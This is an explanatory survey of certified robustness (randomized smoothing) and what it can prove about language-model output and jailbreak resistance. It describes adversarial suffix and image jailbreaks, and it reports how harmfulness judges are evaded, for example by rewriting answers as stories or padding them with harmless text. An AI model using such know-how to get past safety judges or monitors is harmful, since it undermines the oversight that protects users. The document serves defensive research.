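# Certified robustness for generative models: what can be proved about free-form output and jailbreak resistance

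## What does a robustness certificate prove about a classifier?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model keeps a stated behaviour no matter how an attacker changes its input within a stated limit. Researchers developed the idea for classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. For a classifier, the certificate proves that the label stays the same. Chatbots and other generative models return free-form output instead of a label, and attackers try to make them write things that their developers trained them to refuse, so researchers have tried to extend these proofs to generation. How far that can work depends on the details of the original proof, which are easiest to see with images.

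### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that neural networks classified correctly and used numerical optimization to search for the smallest pixel change that would produce a different label. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. One network labelled a series of altered images "ostrich", although it had recognized the originals. They called such inputs adversarial examples. Many of these also fooled other networks, including some trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed it to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, which lets many tiny pixel changes add up to a large effect. Theorists are still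 studying the phenomenon, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Random testing almost never finds adversarial examples, because they lie in what Szegedy and colleagues describe as "pockets", regions of very low probability. On pictures of handwritten digits, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1, the team fooled one small network on every image with a typical change of 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as much, caused that network no errors.

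A directed search does find adversarial examples, but the outcome depends on how good the search is. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example near the input, or the attack may have been too weak, and the failure looks the same either way. Many researchers proposed defences on the evidence that the attacks available at the time failed against them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts how stronger attacks later broke most of these defences.

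A robustness certificate covers every input that an attacker is allowed to make from the original input x. These inputs form the perturbation set. For images, the set usually contains every image within some Euclidean distance r of x, where the distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. A certification procedure either certifies x or abstains. It may certify x only if the model gives every input in the perturbation set the same label as x (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*). If it abstains, the label may change somewhere in the set, or it may be stable and the proof too weak to show it.

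Such proofs are hard to get by analysing a network's internals. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method (one that always determines whether an adversarial example exists within the limit) had worked on a network with more than about 100,000 internal activations. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it doesn't analyse the network's internals.

### Randomized smoothing

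The method builds a new classifier, the smoothed model g, from a base model f and proves something about g. Given an image x, the noise ε is an independent random number for each pixel, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed model returns the label that f is most likely to give the noisy image, so g(x) is the label c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c).

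Write p for the probability of that top label. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p is greater than one half, g gives the same label to every input closer to x than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here R is the certified radius and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A fraction p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the mean. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

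This holds for any network because the smoothed model's label depends on the whole distribution of noisy copies around x. A tiny change to x can flip the base model's label, but it barely moves that distribution, so the smoothed model's label stays the same. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the attacker shifts the image by 0.1, a fifth of a standard deviation. The chance that a noisy copy lands in any given region of image space, however jagged, changes by at most 8 percentage points. The images that f labels "panda" form one such region, so if f labeled 90% of the copies "panda" before the shift, it still does so for at least 82% afterwards.

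The exact radius comes from looking for the worst possible base model. Suppose p is the only thing anyone knows about f. Among all functions that give the top label to a share p of the cloud around x, which one loses the most votes when the cloud moves by δ? Using an argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best test for telling two distributions apart, Cohen and colleagues show that it is a function whose boundary between labels is a flat plane at right angles to the shift. For that function the problem has only one dimension left. Its vote share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift, and this stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). (In the "panda" case the formula raises the guaranteed 82% to 86%.)

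If σ = 0.5 and p is at least 0.9, then R is about 0.64, because Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. A shift of 0.3 leaves the top label with at least 75% of the votes, and a shift of 0.64 could bring it down to an even split. On the usual scale of 255 brightness steps, an attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 can change one pixel by 163 steps or a hundred pixels by 16 steps each. With the same σ, the radius would be 1.16 if p were 0.99 and 0.13 if p were 0.6.

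R is the largest radius that can be proved from p alone, because the flat-boundary model changes its label just beyond R. Actual networks differ from that model, so their labels may hold farther out. Cohen and colleagues tested this by attacking a smoothed classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They changed the label for 17% of the images at 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% at twice the radius. The certificate guarantees nothing at these distances, so the labels of the remaining images may hold, or the attack may have been too weak to change them.

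### How many samples the proof costs

No one can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by running the network many times. Cohen and colleagues run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as the candidate. They then draw 100,000 new copies and count how many receive that label. Reusing the first 100 would tend to overestimate p, because the label was chosen for its high count in that sample.

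They compute a lower confidence bound on p from the count, using a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If k of n copies got the label, the bound is the value of p at which a count of k or more has probability α. With α set to 0.001, the true p lies below the bound in at most one run in a thousand. If the bound is above one half, the procedure puts it into the formula for R and returns the label with its radius. Otherwise it abstains. The top label needs roughly 90,300 votes out of 100,000, or about 930 out of 1,000, to reach a bound of 0.9, as in the example above.

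The only element of chance in the result is α, the small probability that the random noise samples give an unsound estimate of p. If the estimate is sound, no attack within the radius works, so α is not the probability that an attack succeeds.

The number of samples also puts a ceiling on the radius. Even when all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n). For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001 this gives:

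| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Largest possible certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Ten unanimous votes certify almost no radius, a hundred certify a substantial one, and each further tenfold increase in samples adds less. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 100 samples gave about half the radius that 10,000 gave. The paper approximates the relative loss of radius as 1.64z/√n, where z is about 3.3 for α = 0.001, provided that p is above 0.7 for most inputs. Earlier work on image classifiers, *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024), cut the samples by one or two orders of magnitude and commonly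 lost around 20% of the radius. Checking whether one particular radius holds can take even fewer samples, because sampling can stop as soon as the votes settle the question. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) supplies confidence bounds that stay valid under such early stopping.

The full procedure took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that certifying 50,000 images at that rate takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. It trains a second network to predict p in a single run, and Zargarbashi and colleagues similarly replace the slow certificate with a faster test. Both papers calibrate their shortcut on sample inputs, which changes what the guarantee means. If future unaltered inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration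 set, Zargarbashi and colleagues guarantee that on average at most a chosen fraction of inputs will be both approved and flipped, but they guarantee nothing about any single input.

More noise gives a larger radius at the same p, but it also obscures the image for the base model, so p falls. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) shows this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. It reports certified accuracy, the share of test images that get the correct label with a certified radius of at least r. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 86.6% at r = 0 and zero at r = 1. With σ = 1, it was 48.0% at r = 0 and 19.3% at r = 1. The zero would occur with any network, because 10,000 samples at σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius above 0.8, even if every vote agrees.

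Better handling of noise has raised certified accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3 with base models trained on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reached 71% at radius 0.5 by passing each noisy copy through an off-the-shelf diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, before classifying it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports 74% at radius 0.5 and 29% at radius 3. Those results come from only 100 test images, so the increase from 71% to 74% could be luck, but the gain at radius 3 is too large to be explained that way.

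### What the proof uses

The argument holds whether or not the label is correct. A model that labels every picture "panda" has an infinite certified radius. In an ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, randomized smoothing certified 70% of the images at a radius of 0.14, but only 56% were both certified and correctly classified. For the remaining 14%, the certificate guarantees that no permitted attack will change the wrong label. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model. Smoothing does not make the base model any more robust, and anyone who deploys it without the noise and the vote has no certificate.

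The argument needs these things:

- A finite set of labels, fixed in advance. The vote works because thousands of noisy copies can share a label, and because two outputs either carry the same label or do not.
- A distance between inputs. With Gaussian noise it is the Euclidean distance, and Cohen and colleagues show that p alone supports no guarantee beyond that ball. Turning a photograph by a few degrees looks harmless to a person and usually lands far outside it.
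- A noise distribution that shifts by a known amount when the input shifts. It need not be Gaussian: *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the guarantee for noise in general, given a measure of distance between two noise distributions, and versions for text delete or replace words at random. The noise rule must not change within the certified region, though. Sun and colleagues let σ vary from image to image, and for that they have to certify separately that σ is constant around each one.
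- A decision threshold, here one half of the votes.
- Independent samples, with noise that the attacker cannot foresee. The attacker in Zargarbashi and colleagues may know every weight in the network but not the random numbers drawn for the test.

The list does not include the attacker's method or the network's design and training. A guarantee of this kind, which covers every attack in the perturbation set, is called a worst-case certificate.

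### Language models and jailbreaks

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The system draws one token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The same prompt can therefore get different answers on different runs. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, list this as one way language models differ from the image classifiers that most verification methods were built for. Developers also train the models on human judgements of their answers to steer them away from harmful content, so the trained models refuse some requests.

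A jailbreak is a prompt built to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. People write some jailbreaks by hand and find others with the same sort of optimization that produces adversarial images. In the second case, a program searches for a suffix, a string of tokens that makes the model comply when the attacker appends it to the request. If the model also accepts images, the attacker can alter the image instead of the text. Seferis and colleagues describe such an attack, in which the image can be unrelated to the request.

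Failed attacks can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that earlier attack programs could split a text into tokens differently during the search than the model did when answering. After they corrected this mismatch, the four non-random defences they tested stopped between 0% and 2% of the attacks. Against defences that add random noise, the improved attack with a 20-token suffix still failed more than 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues do not consider that robustness. They were attacking detectors, which label a prompt harmful or harmless before the model answers, and 20 tokens are enough for the plain words "do not answer this question", which can change a detector's label from harmful to harmless. They think successful suffixes exist and the noise kept the search from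 finding them.

The certificate applies to the detector, which can be certified because it returns one of two labels. A chatbot's answer is a sequence of tokens, and it has a label only after a person or program has judged it.

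## What could a certificate promise about free text?

The most direct way to certify a chatbot would be to treat every possible answer as a label and take a vote among its answers to noisy copies of the prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible answers of 100 tokens. Seferis and colleagues call smoothing over so many classes "essentially useless". A vote can work with any number of labels as long as most of the answers are the same, but whole texts rarely match.

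Olivier and Raj (2021) ran into this problem with speech recognition in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. Even with their most stable models, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, although speech should be an easy case because each recording has one correct transcript. When all 100 transcripts differ, the leading one has a single vote, so the lower confidence bound on its probability is 0.00001 (for α = 0.001) and the procedure has to abstain.

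Voting word by word worked better than voting on whole transcripts. At the higher of two noise levels, one model got 63% of the words wrong from a single noisy copy of the recording, 69% with a vote over 100 whole transcripts, and 50% with a word-by-word vote over 16 transcripts. The word-by-word vote uses the timing of each word in the recording to line the transcripts up. Chatbot answers are harder to line up, because two good answers may make their points in a different order and each token changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it.

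A model can answer the same prompt differently even without added noise. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to pick the most probable token at every step. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 responses. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the server handles requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which it adds numbers, which affects rounding. After the company rewrote the software to remove this effect, all 1,000 texts were identical. Higher numerical precision also helps. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*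 (2025), changing the system configuration altered over 90% of one model's answers to mathematics problems in a 16-bit number format, but 2.2% in a 32-bit format.

So engineers can remove this part of the scatter, but not the noise that smoothing adds to the prompt. A model may well respond to an altered prompt with different, equally good wording, and an exact-match vote counts every rewording as a new label. A useful certificate must prove some other property of the output, unless there is a much stronger reason to insist on the exact text.

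### The exact text stays the same

Stability means that no permitted attack can change the output's sequence of tokens. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) defines it for poisoning attacks, which alter up to k of a model's training examples. The same definition applies to attacks that alter the prompt.

Their example is a laboratory instruction to add 2.3 g of copper sulphate (CuSO4) to a solution and heat it to 60 °C. In the altered version, the chemist adds 2.2 g of CuSO3, a different compound, and heats the solution to 59 °C. The two sentences look alike, but every figure and formula matters, so here it makes sense to require that no token change.

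### The text stays within a distance

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) lets the output change but proves a limit on how far it can move. The method needs a distance d between any two outputs. As in ordinary randomized smoothing, it runs the base model on many noisy copies of the input x. It then looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, where a ball is the set of all outputs within some radius of a central one. The smoothed model's output g(x) is the center of that ball. A few outlying outputs don't move the center, because they can fall outside the ball.

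Suppose the attacker can shift the input by at most r. Draw a ball around g(x) that holds slightly more than a share Φ(r/σ) of the noisy outputs, and call its radius ρ. (For r = σ the share is 84%.) By the bound of Cohen and colleagues, this ball still holds more than half of the outputs after any permitted shift to an input x′. The smallest ball that holds half of the outputs for x′ therefore has a radius of at most ρ, and its center is g(x′). Since one ball holds at least half of these outputs and the other more than half, they must overlap in some output y. The distance from g(x) to y is at most ρ, and so is the distance from y to g(x′), which gives

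d(g(x), g(x′)) ≤ 2ρ.

Finding the smallest ball exactly is often too slow, so Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This loosens the limit to 3ρ. The procedure abstains if the samples do not establish that the ball is good enough, and otherwise its guarantee holds with 99% confidence. The proof relies on the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Distances based on squared differences satisfy it only up to a factor of 2, which raises their limit to 10ρ.

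Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on face detection, image generation and image reconstruction. For face detection, at the lower of two noise settings, the median certificate guaranteed that the boxes drawn around faces before and after an attack would overlap by at least 80%. Kumar and Goldstein list language among the outputs the method could cover, but none of their experiments used text.

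Text lacks a distance that is small for harmless changes and large for serious ones. A common method converts each text into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and measures the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, took correct answers and changed only the key fact, such as replacing "Paris" with "Madrid". The contradictory pairs had an average similarity of 0.91, or a distance of 0.09. Cosine distance is of the squared kind, so the limit is 10ρ. To exclude a contradiction at that distance, ρ would have to be below 0.009. With r = σ, about 84% of the noisy answers would have to lie within a tenth of that distance. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) describes the same weakness in methods that compare whole outputs, because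 an answer can stay similar overall and still change a critical name, relation or conclusion.

### The meaning stays the same

A certificate could instead guarantee that every permitted input produces an answer with the same meaning as the original. Seferis and colleagues propose this for models that accept images. A language model groups answers that have the same meaning, and each answer counts as a vote for its group. The two versions of Feynman's birthplace would probably land in one group. But Queens is only part of New York City, so someone still has to decide whether the lost detail matters.

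*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) distinguishes between texts with the same symbols, the same grammatical form and the same meaning. If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. The paper's automatic comparison may break this rule because it is "slightly 'soft'" and sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. A chain of near matches can then connect two answers that differ in substance, and the group the program puts an answer in may depend on which earlier answer it is compared with.

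Programs also classify equivalent answers as different. Hoche and colleagues tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming the capital, the average score was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 means equivalent. Splitting equivalent answers scatters the votes and shrinks the certified radius. Merging different answers, such as "Paris" and "Madrid", is much worse, because an attacker can then change the fact while the answer still counts as unchanged under the certificate.

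Hoche and colleagues trained a program to compare facts, and it improved existing methods for spotting unreliable answers in 120 of 126 test settings. That is an improvement on average, but a certificate requires a limit on how often the comparison is wrong. Their comparisons also depend on one key fact per question. A long answer contains many facts, and it is less clear when two such answers are equivalent.

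### A judged property stays the same

For jailbreaks, it may be enough to certify that the answer stays harmless. A judge assigns each text one of a few labels, and the certificate guarantees that the label does not change. This provides the short list of labels that smoothing requires.

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) define the judge as a function that returns 1 for an objectionable answer and 0 for any other. They say the judge can be a search for a fixed opening such as "Sure, here's how", a second language model, a trained classifier, or people. They acknowledge that the decision is often subjective, so two judges may label the same answer differently.

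Suppose a chatbot refuses a request for instructions to make explosives, and an attacker then adds a suffix to the request. The guarantee holds if the chatbot refuses again, writes a poem, or gives a false but harmless account of the history of chemistry, so an attacker can make the chatbot useless without violating the guarantee.

### A specified output stays out of reach

Validity means that an attacker cannot make the model produce any output in a specified harmful set. Ghitu and Wicker illustrate it with two cleaning tips. One recommends bleach and water, and the other recommends bleach and ammonia, which together give off toxic gas. The first tip begins with "You" and the second with "To". Under a stability certificate, changing the first word counts as a failure, even though a safe tip could also begin with "To". A validity certificate allows that change as long as the output doesn't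 recommend bleach and ammonia.

Neither property can replace the other. Validity would not protect the chemist, because 2.2 g is not a harmful quantity in itself and that sentence is probably not in the harmful set. If the model recommended ammonia to the cleaner before any attack, stability would preserve that advice. A failed stability certificate also does not establish whether an attacker can produce harmful text or only a different greeting.

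There is one link between them. If the original answer lies outside the harmful set and the attacker cannot change it, the attacker cannot produce a harmful answer either. The trouble is that stability is hard to prove for more than a few tokens. Ghitu and Wicker measured both properties on ensembles of 20 models that vote on each token. These are their averages for the basic certificates on OLMo-1B, a small open language model:

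| Training examples the attacker may alter | Tokens certified as unchanged | Tokens certified before the attacker can induce a specified harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.1 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 19.3 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 9.2 |

The two columns measure different things at slightly different sampling settings, so their ratio has no exact meaning. Still, a certificate that covers half a token is useless for protecting an answer.

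Validity is easier to prove partly because it covers less. A certificate against the phrase "mix bleach with ammonia" does not cover "combine ammonia and bleach". In the experiments, the harmful set for each prompt was a single known answer. Ghitu and Wicker thought that a model was unlikely to reproduce that answer word for word, so they made the test harsher by assuming that it had already written the first few tokens. The harmful set is easier to specify when few outputs are possible. For an assistant that must call the right one of 150 tools, they counted every other valid call as harmful. For free text, one could define the harmful set as everything a judge labels harmful. If the original answer is harmless, validity then gives the same guarantee as proving that the judge's label won't change.

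### The probability stays below a number

A chatbot normally draws its tokens at random, so a forbidden answer may be very unlikely without being impossible. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a certificate that the probability of a forbidden text y is at most some number ε for every prompt, including prompts an attacker designs. For a health-advice chatbot, y could be a particular plan for tax fraud and ε one in a billion.

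The limit applies to each text separately, so a model could satisfy it and still be certain to give tax advice, if it gave each of a trillion rewordings of the plan a probability of one in a trillion. No one can list all the forbidden texts, so Emde and colleagues check the limit on a finite sample of them.

### Which part of the system the guarantee covers

Some guarantees cover only a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proves that a harmful prompt keeps its "harmful" label when an attacker adds up to a set number of tokens. This covers only prompts that the filter recognizes as harmful without the attack, which was 92% of a test set with the language model Llama 2 as the filter. If a prompt gets past the filter, the certificate places no limit on what the chatbot writes.

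A detector's certificate can also extend too far. Chen and colleagues define a "Human Bound" as the largest number of tokens that can be replaced in a prompt without changing the verdict of someone who understands it, whichever replacements are chosen. Replacing the single token "bomb" with "cake" can turn a dangerous request into a harmless one. A detector certified to keep calling the dangerous request harmful after any one-token replacement would therefore have to misclassify the harmless version.

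Other guarantees concern a vote. In SmoothLLM, a defence by Robey and colleagues, the system answers several randomly altered copies of the prompt, a judge labels the answers, and the majority label wins. The user receives a randomly chosen answer with the winning label, so its wording and accuracy depend on which copy the system picked. Seferis and colleagues point out that their own harmful-or-harmless version returns only the label. If an operator sees the verdict "harmless" and then releases the base model's answer to the original prompt, the certificate does not cover that answer. A 90% vote for "harmless" means that one altered copy in ten led to a harmful answer, and the original prompt might do the same.

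Stability, center smoothing and the probability limit apply to the output that the certified system gives the user.

| Promise | Who or what decides whether it holds | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact text is unchanged (stability) | A token-by-token comparison | Whether the original answer was true or harmless |
| The text stays within a distance | The chosen distance function | Small changes that reverse a fact |
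| The meaning is unchanged | A person or program that compares two answers | Mistakes in the comparison, and whether the shared meaning is true |
| A judged property is unchanged | The judge | The judge's mistakes, and everything about the answer except that property |
| A specified harmful output is impossible (validity) | Whoever defines the harmful set | Harmful texts outside the set, and all other changes |
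| Each forbidden text has a probability below a number | Whoever selects the forbidden texts, together with the calculated limit for each | Texts missing from the sample, and the total probability of all rewordings |

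## Can a judge turn generated text back into a label?

Randomized smoothing counts labels, so it can be applied to generated text if a judge labels each answer. In September 2025, Seferis and colleagues worked out the details for vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. Their method assumes the attacker can change only the image, so it adds Gaussian noise only to the image.

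The model and the judge together form a classifier that takes in an image and returns a label. Cohen and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works internally, so it still holds when one language model writes a paragraph and a second one labels it. The first model can also pick its tokens at random, because each image still has a fixed probability of getting the label "harmless". If that probability is p, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), as for photographs.

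### Three kinds of label

*Scaling Randomized Smoothing to state-of-the-art Vision-Language Models*, an earlier workshop paper by Seferis, used only the labels "harmful" and "harmless". Its certificate guarantees that no small change to the image can turn the majority verdict from "harmless" to "harmful".

The 2025 paper adds a version for robots. Here the model's output is a command from a fixed list, such as "base-forward", "gripper-open" or "base-turn-left-fast", and each command is a label. The judge only has to correct typing errors. If the model always writes a valid command, an exact comparison is enough and there is no judge error to worry about. (The certificate covers which command wins the vote, and the winning command may still drive the robot into a wall.)

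For free text in general, the votes go to groups of answers with the same meaning, and the count works like this:

1. The program makes n noisy copies of the image, and the model answers the prompt for each copy.
2. The program stores the first answer with a count of one.
3. For each later answer, the judge decides whether it means the same as an answer already stored. If so, the program adds one to that answer's count. Otherwise it stores the new answer with a count of one.
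4. The program returns the stored answer with the highest count, together with the count.

Suppose four noisy copies of a photograph produce the answers "A dog", "This is a dog", "A wolf" and "The animal is a dog". The program groups the three dog answers together and returns the first of them, "A dog", with three votes out of four.

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that every vote is an independent trial with the same probability. This procedure does not meet that assumption, because the stored answers that define the labels come from the same sample as the votes, so the question put to the judge changes during the count. One could fix this as Cohen and colleagues do for labels, by choosing a reference answer from a small first batch and counting matches only among fresh copies. The harmful-or-harmless version avoids the problem if the operator decides in advance to certify "harmless".

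### Correcting for the judge's errors

Judges make mistakes, so the share of answers that the judge calls harmless may differ from the share that are harmless. Write q for the probability that the judge calls an answer harmless, and p for the probability that it really is. Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge mislabels both kinds of answer at the same rate ε, which is below one half. An answer can get the label "harmless" because it is harmless and the judge is right, or because it is harmful and the judge is wrong. Therefore

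q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε,

and solving for p gives

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

The procedure puts the lower confidence bound for q into this formula. If the bound is 0.8 and ε is 0.1, p is at least 0.875. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius rises from 0.42 to 0.58.

A worse judge leads to a larger radius. When most answers are harmless, a judge with equal error rates has more harmless answers to mislabel than harmful ones, so the true majority is larger than the one it counted. Seferis and colleagues conclude that nobody needs to know ε. As long as ε is below one half and the bound on q is above one half, p is at least as large as q, so the uncorrected radius is safe.

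The same fact makes the correction risky when ε is uncertain. An operator who knows only that the error rate is at most 0.1 might put 0.1 into the formula and get 0.875, but if the actual rate is 0.02, the correct value is 0.81. Using an upper limit on ε can therefore give too high a value, so the safe choice is zero.

### When the judge errs in one direction

The argument depends on the two error rates being equal. The following calculation is not in the paper by Seferis and colleagues. Suppose the judge never flags a harmless answer but passes a share e of the harmful ones. Then q = p + (1 − p)e, so

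p = (q − e)/(1 − e).

With q = 0.55 and e = 0.2, p is 0.35/0.8, or about 0.44. The judge labels most of the answers harmless, but most are harmful. The formula for equal errors would give 0.58. This judge is wrong about only 11% of the answers, so an overall error rate far below one half does not guarantee that the judge's majority label matches the true majority.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction with separate error rates, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If the judge passes a share a of harmful answers and flags a share b of harmless ones, then

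p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b).

Setting a = b gives the formula of Seferis and colleagues, and setting b = 0 gives the one-sided formula. Most answers are therefore harmless only if q is greater than (1 + a − b)/2. For the judge with e = 0.2, more than 60% of the votes would have to be "harmless".

In the general formula, p falls as a grows and rises as b grows. Anyone with a reliable upper limit on a can therefore set b to zero and still get a valid bound. This often reduces the radius only slightly. If 90% of the votes are "harmless" and σ is 0.5, a perfect judge gives a radius of 0.64. A judge that passes 20% of harmful answers gives 0.58, one that passes half gives 0.42, and one that passes 80% gives zero.

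Even a poor judge could support a useful certificate if its miss rate were known for the specific answers being certified. Usually only its average over many prompts is known, but a certificate covers one prompt and one image. For example, a judge might miss 2% of harmful answers overall because it misses all of them for one prompt in fifty. On such a prompt, it could vote "harmless" every time even if every answer were harmful. More noisy copies would not help, because the judge would make the same mistake on each answer.

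The attacker may also influence the miss rate. If the operator certifies a clean image, only the judge's errors on answers to noisy copies of that image matter, and the attacker hasn't influenced those. But a deployed system may receive an image that the attacker has already altered. The alteration could make the model phrase a harmful answer in a way the judge tends to miss, and any correction based on the judge's usual miss rate would then be wrong.

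The certificate for the judge's verdict still holds whatever errors the judge makes. The proof treats the model and judge as one classifier, so no image change within the radius can flip the majority verdict, even a change designed to fool the judge. This worst-case certificate covers the claim that the judge calls most answers harmless. Concluding that most answers are harmless requires correcting for the judge's errors, so the certificate for that claim is conditional on the judge's error rates.

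### The experiment with LLaVA

Seferis and colleagues tested the harmful-or-harmless version on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with Google's open language model Gemma 2 9B as the judge. They used 40 harmful prompts from an earlier image attack by Qi and colleagues, with noise level σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. Certified accuracy here means the share of prompts judged "harmless" with at least a given radius.

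| Noisy copies | Average radius, compared with 10,000 copies | Loss of certified accuracy, compared with 10,000 copies | Time on four A100 graphics cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 50% | about 15% | 2.8 seconds |
| 1,000 | about 83% | about 5% | 38 seconds |
| 10,000 | 100% | none | not reported |

(The radius and accuracy figures for 1,000 copies follow from the paper's comparisons of 100 copies with 1,000 and with 10,000.)

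Certification took around 1.6 seconds for up to about 50 copies, because the graphics cards process the copies in parallel, almost as fast as a single answer. Seferis and colleagues note that this speed advantage may disappear on a server that already fills its batches with other users' requests. At the rate for 1,000 copies, 10,000 copies would take more than six minutes.

The radius ratios are a poor measure of LLaVA's robustness. Even if every vote were "harmless", the confidence bound alone would give 47% of the full radius at 100 copies and 77% at 1,000, close to the measured ratios. The ratios do show that using fewer copies works about as well for a vision-language model as for an image classifier. The paper reports the same pattern at σ = 0.25 and σ = 1, with Llama 3.2 11B, and with a second set of images.

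Prompt 7 failed to certify because LLaVA gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy copies, leaving no "harmless" majority to protect. A handful of samples is enough to predict such a failure without running the full procedure. Llama 3.2 produced votes that were closer to unanimously "harmless" across the prompts, which Seferis and colleagues attribute to its stronger safety training.

The certified changes are small. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, the radius is at most 1.60. Changing every color value in a 336 by 336 pixel color image by one step out of 255 would be unnoticeable, but it would move the image by a distance of 2.28, outside the certified region. The paper says its method provably defends against recent attacks. It reports radii and certified accuracy, but not how often those attacks succeed against the smoothed system.

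The paper also reports no measured error rate for Gemma 2 as a judge, only an expectation of "near-perfect accuracy." The judge saw only the answer, without the question. An answer such as "Yes, that would work" may be harmless or harmful depending on what the user asked, so the setup itself is likely to cause some errors.

### How often judges are wrong

Other researchers have measured judges against human labels, and the two error rates are rarely equal. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open models built for judging on 100 answers, half of them harmful. They also had another language model rewrite the answers in different styles and, in a separate test, added harmless text before and after each answer. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) used 596 human-labeled answers and included general chat models instructed to act as judges.

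The last column of the table applies the condition q > (1 + a − b)/2. It gives the threshold that the share of "harmless" votes must exceed before most answers are in fact harmless.

| Judge and type of answer | Harmful answers passed | Harmless answers flagged | "Harmless" votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 46% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% | 45% |
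| HarmBench classifier, answers rewritten as stories | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| ShieldGemma, answers rewritten as stories | 70% | 4% | 83% |
| WildGuard, harmless text before and after | 100% | 0% | no share is enough |
| Phi-3.5-mini, chat model | 35% | 13% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat model | 83% | 1% | 91% |

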